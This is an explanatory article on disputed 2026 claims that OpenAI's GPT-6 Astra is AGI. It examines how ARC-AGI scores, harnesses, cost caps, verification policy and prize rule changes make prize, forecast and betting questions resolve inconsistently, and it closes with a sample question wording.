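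Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he credited Astra and its training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. The amount of hardware shows how much OpenAI spent on training but doesn't measure what the model can learn. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

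Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported Huang making the same claim in March, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. At the time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If AGI had already arrived in March, Astra's score can't have established it.

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, because Nvidia sells chips used for AI. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. The missing definition is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can say what would count against the claim.

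Mike Knoop was closer to undecided. He wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which doesn't imply that Astra has failed at something an AGI would do. This fits the foundation's view that the games cover too little to settle whether Astra is AGI.

The AGI Society, which has an academic conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it had only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions.

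The society also included ten tasks proposed by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score was 99.9%, but the society listed results well below that on other tests, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results show that the 99.9% is not typical of Astra's performance, though without human results for comparison, they don't show that Astra is worse than people at such work.

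The society also raised the problem of which system an AGI claim refers to. Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and check it. Even if the proof is correct, one model's discovery can't be combined with another's game scores to show that either is AGI.

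Some experts doubt that a better test would settle the question. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Johnson, another expert in the article, did not believe that Astra was AGI, on the grounds that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgement but a weak reason to conclude that Astra is not AGI, since it also undermines that conclusion.

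The foundation has a definition of AGI, which commits it to more than Johnson's objection does. Under that definition, it could call Astra "not AGI" if it found skills that people can learn and Astra can't, or "AGI" if it had good evidence that no such skills remained. Knoop's "yet" is compatible with either verdict, but apart from Chollet's test of running out of tasks, the foundation has not said what evidence would be enough.

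## ARC-AGI scores as resolution criteria for prizes, forecasts and bets

A forecast, bet or prize on AI progress needs a resolution criterion, a condition stated in advance that decides the outcome. ARC-AGI scores look suitable because an outside organisation publishes them as numbers, but two forecasting questions about when AI would reach 85% on ARC resolved in opposite ways after the same o3-preview result in December 2024.

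### What the wording has to fix

Each item in this table has changed the answer to a question about ARC, or easily could:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version | The prize contest moved from ARC-AGI-1 to the much harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 |
| Task set | o3-preview scored 91.5% on the public tasks and 87.5% on the semi-private ones |
| Threshold | Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 misses 85% but rounds to it |
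| Cost limit | o3-preview passed 85% only in runs that cost far more than $10,000 |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another |
| Permitted training | OpenAI had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks |
| Verifier | Developers have announced near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores that the foundation never checked |
| Date | A system can reach a score weeks before anyone publishes it or pays a prize for it |

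Even an exact threshold needs a rule for averaging, because some tasks have more than one test input. The 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 test inputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for the contest, defines the score as the share of test inputs answered correctly in each task, averaged over tasks. On its contest page, ARC Prize instead defines the score as the average over all test outputs.

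Suppose that 52 of the 120 tasks have two test inputs and the rest have one. A system gets one input wrong on 36 of the two-input tasks and makes no other mistakes. Its score averaged over tasks, with half credit for those 36 tasks, is (120 − 18)/120, or 85.0%. Its score averaged over outputs is 136/172, or 79.1%. The system would therefore win a prize that requires 85% only if the rules average over tasks.

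People also have to decide whether they are betting on a score or on AGI. Suppose two friends bet on whether AGI will exist by 2030 and agree to count 85% on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI. One of them thinks there is a 90% chance that a system will reach that score by then, but only a 20% chance that AGI will exist. At even odds, she should bet "yes". The agreement may still be sensible, since it avoids an argument in 2030, but their odds aren't a forecast of AGI.

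### Why nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025

The foundation's own contest is the best-documented case. According to the *ARC Prize 2025* contest page, the grand prize for scoring 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 was $700,000, up from $600,000 in 2024. Entries had to run without internet access on about $50 worth of computing, twice the 2024 allowance. Teams had to publish their code before they learned their final private score. If nobody qualified, the prize would carry over to a later contest.

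These rules still contained two inconsistencies. The page required "at least 85%" in one place and a score that surpassed 85% in another, which would matter if a team scored exactly 85% by solving 102 of 120 tasks. It also gave the efficiency requirement as about $2.50 per task, but $50 across the 240 hidden tasks is only $0.21 per task. Nobody came close enough to the threshold for either inconsistency to matter.

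ARC Prize announced its 2024 winners on 6 December 2024. The winning entry had scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Two weeks later, ARC Prize published a score of 87.5% for o3-preview on the semi-private tasks. Higher scores also followed the 2025 contest, which NVARC won with 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July.

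The ban on internet access excluded all of these commercial models, and the open-source rule would have required their makers to open-source them. A $700,000 prize gives a large company little reason to publish its best model, so the lack of a winner is weak evidence of what such companies can build.

The compute limit was just as restrictive. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, can write about 21 million tokens in the 12 hours allowed on the contest's hardware, or 62,000 per test input. The expensive run of o3-preview averaged 57 million tokens per task. Tokens from different models take different amounts of computation, but o3-preview's method plainly wouldn't fit within the limit.

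The grand prize would have gone unclaimed in 2025 even if someone had built an AGI, as long as it was secret or expensive to run. Yet the foundation's results page for that year put the words "AGI remains unsolved" above the news that the prize was unclaimed, which invites readers to take the unclaimed prize as evidence about AGI. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's more careful technical report on the contest, attributes the remaining gap in accuracy mainly to engineering and the gap in efficiency to missing scientific ideas. Sol's 92.5% a few months later fits the claim about accuracy, and no contest result has yet contradicted the claim about efficiency.

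### What "grand prize" means in 2026

For 2026, the foundation split the contest into an ARC-AGI-2 track, an ARC-AGI-3 track and a prize for papers. It also stopped tying the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the page with that track's rules, exists in two versions:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Main award | $425,000 for the top score | $275,000 grand prize for the best write-up of a solution |
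| Other guaranteed awards | $75,000 for second to fifth place | $275,000 for the top eight scores |
| Bonus for 85% on the private set | $200,000 | $150,000 |

In the earlier version, ARC Prize said the grand prize would go to the top score because ARC-AGI-2 was in its last year as an official contest. The winner also had to pass an interview and meet a condition on "solution type". In the later version, judges mark each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria and average the marks. A team can therefore win the grand prize without reaching 85% or getting the highest score. In both versions, the 85% bonus rolls forward to 2027 if nobody earns it.

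The ARC-AGI-3 track keeps the older arrangement. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%, and carries the money over if none does. The foundation lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, but the same obstacles to winning the prize apply to that model as to its predecessors.

Open entries are far behind. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone award, for the best open solution by 30 June, to The Duck from Tufa Labs. The Duck uses a 27-billion-parameter model that plays by writing and running Python. SARBLOH later scored 16.53% on the hidden games, 13.7 times The Duck's score of about 1.2% on the same hardware, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, Case and Danger combined their symbolic solver with NVARC's 2025 system and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

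Those standings are provisional, and private scores for ARC-AGI-2 were not yet available in November. ARC Prize closed submissions on 2 November and scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

### Which scores the foundation verifies

Many questions about ARC rely on the ARC Prize Foundation to decide which scores count, so its testing policy is in effect part of their resolution criteria. The foundation puts results on its verified leaderboard in two ways.

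The foundation chooses which commercial models to test. To qualify, a company's model service normally needs gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. The rationale is that paying customers push the company to build a generally useful model rather than one tuned to the benchmark. This is only a partial safeguard, because a large company can train for its customers and for ARC. The foundation does not allow web search, and it calculates costs from public list prices. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the result no later than 30 days after release.

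Independent developers can post their work on the community leaderboard, and the foundation's board may select an exceptional open-source entry for verification. The entry must run from a Kaggle notebook in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. It may use outside computers and commercial models, which the prize contest forbids. Developers may spend any amount on training a model beforehand.

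The foundation then compares the entry's public and semi-private scores, which must be within 10 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A system that had memorized the public tasks would fail this check, but one trained on thousands of synthetic puzzles might pass because it could do equally well on both sets.

Three academics review the policy, but not each result. One is Melanie Mitchell, whose group ran the experiments that replaced ARC's digits with symbols. Some AI laboratories donate to the foundation, but the policy gives donors no say in testing and bars staff with a personal interest in a laboratory from decisions about it.

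The foundation's discretion is a risk for bettors. A system could reach the threshold without being selected for testing, and a question that requires verification would then resolve "no". The foundation can change its selection criteria at any time and can withdraw a result if it finds a violation. It also applies its cost cap inconsistently. Astra's runs all exceeded the $10,000 limit, although ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that, according to a note on the page. If a question required a score "under ARC Prize's testing policy", bettors could dispute whether Astra's score counted.

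### Two answers to the same o3 result

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a question on the year by which an AI would score at least 85% on Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Only four people made forecasts, and their median was July 2026. The site resolved the question as 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3-preview.

On Manifold, where people trade in play money, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* resolved "no" for 2024. The question restricted cost to an amount "roughly in line with" ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. One commenter pointed out that o3 had passed 85%, but at a cost well above that limit. o3's expensive run scored 91.5%. Its cheap run, at an estimated $6,677, scored 82.8%, and about nine more correct puzzles out of 400 would have changed the answer.

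The question's author had written in advance that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price, and o3-preview turned out to be one. Three months later, the foundation adopted a higher stand-in price, which raised its estimate for the cheap run to about $67,000. If that run had scored 85%, the question would have resolved "yes" in December and looked wrong in March.

The cost limit probably delayed a "yes" resolution by a year at most. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, or about $4,700 for 400 tasks. Traders had given an 82% chance of a qualifying result by the end of 2025.

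Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had almost the same title as the one that resolved in December 2024. In February 2025 it still showed a median forecast of February 2026, from six people. A reader who saw only that forecast could have thought the event was still a year away.

### Forecasts about the prize

The foundation's rule changes complicated questions about the grand prize. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49% in December 2024. Its creator promised to keep the bar at 85% on the private set even if the organisers changed the requirements. But the organisers kept the 85% and changed the puzzles, and the wording left it unclear which version counted. One trader complained that switching to a harder set was unfair to people who had worked on solutions. A similar Manifold question included "v1,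 2024 dataset" in its title.

Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* specified ARC-AGI-2 and stood at 9% in November 2025. It would resolve YES if the foundation awarded "any portion of the $1 million Grand Prize", but the grand prize was $700,000, and $1 million was the total of all the 2025 prizes. The error made no difference that year because nobody qualified for the grand prize.

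A later Manifold question used the same phrase with a deadline of January 2027, and one copy shows it at 45%. If the foundation pays for the best write-up in December 2026, someone will have won a prize called the grand prize without reaching 85%. A trader could argue for "yes" because of the name. "No" seems the better answer, because the question's background section defines the prize as the reward for the first open system to reach 85%. But the rules changed after the question's author had described them, and the criterion didn't cover that case.

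Manifold's market *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* has the same problem. Traders gave a 25% chance to 2025–2026, 44% to 2027–2029 and 28% to 2030–2049.

Some questions asked for a number instead. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked for the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August 2025, and the median forecast from 124 forecasters was 23.95%. Despite its name, the public leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks. NVARC's winning score of 24.03% is close to the forecast, but it came from the private set in November, so it can't be used to check the forecast.

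Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked about the winner's final accuracy and specified which column of the foundation's leaderboard would settle it. Another Manifold question, "ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?", stood at 6% in one copy. By the end of the year, the best contest entry had scored 24%, but the foundation had verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's software built around Gemini 3 Pro. The title alone doesn't settle which score counts, so it left much more room for dispute than the Good Judgment Open question did.

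None of these questions uses an ARC score to decide whether AGI exists. Manifold's questions about AGI use other tests, such as an official declaration by a major laboratory or a score above 95% on a definition by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed cover different areas, so they are harder to pass by practising one kind of puzzle. A declaration is easier to check, but it lets an organisation with its own interests decide the outcome, and people may still disagree about what was declared. After Brockman's remarks about the "AGI era", for example, traders could argue over whether OpenAI had officially declared anything.

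### Resolving Astra and o3 under different wordings

Astra's result of September 2026 gives different answers under five plausible wordings:

| Condition | Answer for Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 with any harness | Yes | It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter |
| At least 85% with the Standard harness | No | Its best score was 62.7% |
| Fewer actions than the human baseline | Unclear | It used fewer on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average |
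| At least 85% by an open system within the prize's compute limit | No | Astra is a closed model that runs on its maker's machines |
| The foundation declares that the system is AGI | No | ARC Prize said it was not claiming this |

The condition about actions is the least clear, although it sounds the most exact. The answer is "yes" if the condition refers to the average level and "no" if it refers to every level. The result also comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort and uses the baseline the foundation adopted in April, which is easier than the one used at launch. The meaning of a question written in March without a fixed baseline could have changed before Astra existed.

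Whether o3-preview met the condition "at least 85% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024" depends on the cost cap. Without a cap, it did, because its expensive run scored 87.5%. With a cap of $10,000 per run, it did not, because only the cheap run met the cap and it scored 75.7%. With a cap of $10,000 per task, the expensive run passes at the price ARC Prize assumed in December 2024, fails at the price it adopted in March 2025, and passes at the price it adopted in December 2025.

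### Writing a better question

The o3 case suggests fixing the prices used to calculate a model's cost, as well as the cost cap. Question writers can use list prices on the day the score appears and exclude later estimates. For a model without a list price, they could cap the number of tokens instead, although that favours models that do more computation per token.

The question also needs to specify which harnesses are allowed. A strict question can require the Standard harness by name, while a looser one could adopt Chollet's position in the dispute over Sol's score. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general-purpose settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every user of the company's interface can switch on, provided the settings and cost are clearly reported. This rule would allow OpenAI's memory features but exclude instructions written for the games.

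Limits on training are the hardest terms to enforce, because outsiders usually can't see what a company trained on. If ARC data were banned, the resolver would have to take the company's word that it wasn't used, so it's safer to allow any training and accept that the question is about performance. Someone who wants to bet on skill-acquisition efficiency would do better with a test that nobody can have practised for, such as the first published scores on the next version of ARC-AGI.

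A question that follows these rules might read:

> By 30 January 2028, will the ARC Prize Foundation publish a score of at least 85.0%, before rounding, on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 for a model released before 1 January 2028? The score must come from one run with the Standard harness and cost no more than $10,000 at list prices on the day of publication. Any training is allowed. The harness, scoring formula and human baseline are those in use on 1 December 2026. Changes to the contest's prizes have no effect. A score the foundation withdraws by the deadline does not count. If no qualifying score appears, for whatever reason, the answer is no.

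The extra 30 days match the foundation's limit for publishing results. Astra's best Standard run would fail on both score and cost. For later models, the resolver would have to use the foundation's separate report on each one, because the results list on ARC Prize's website omits both the harness and the cost.
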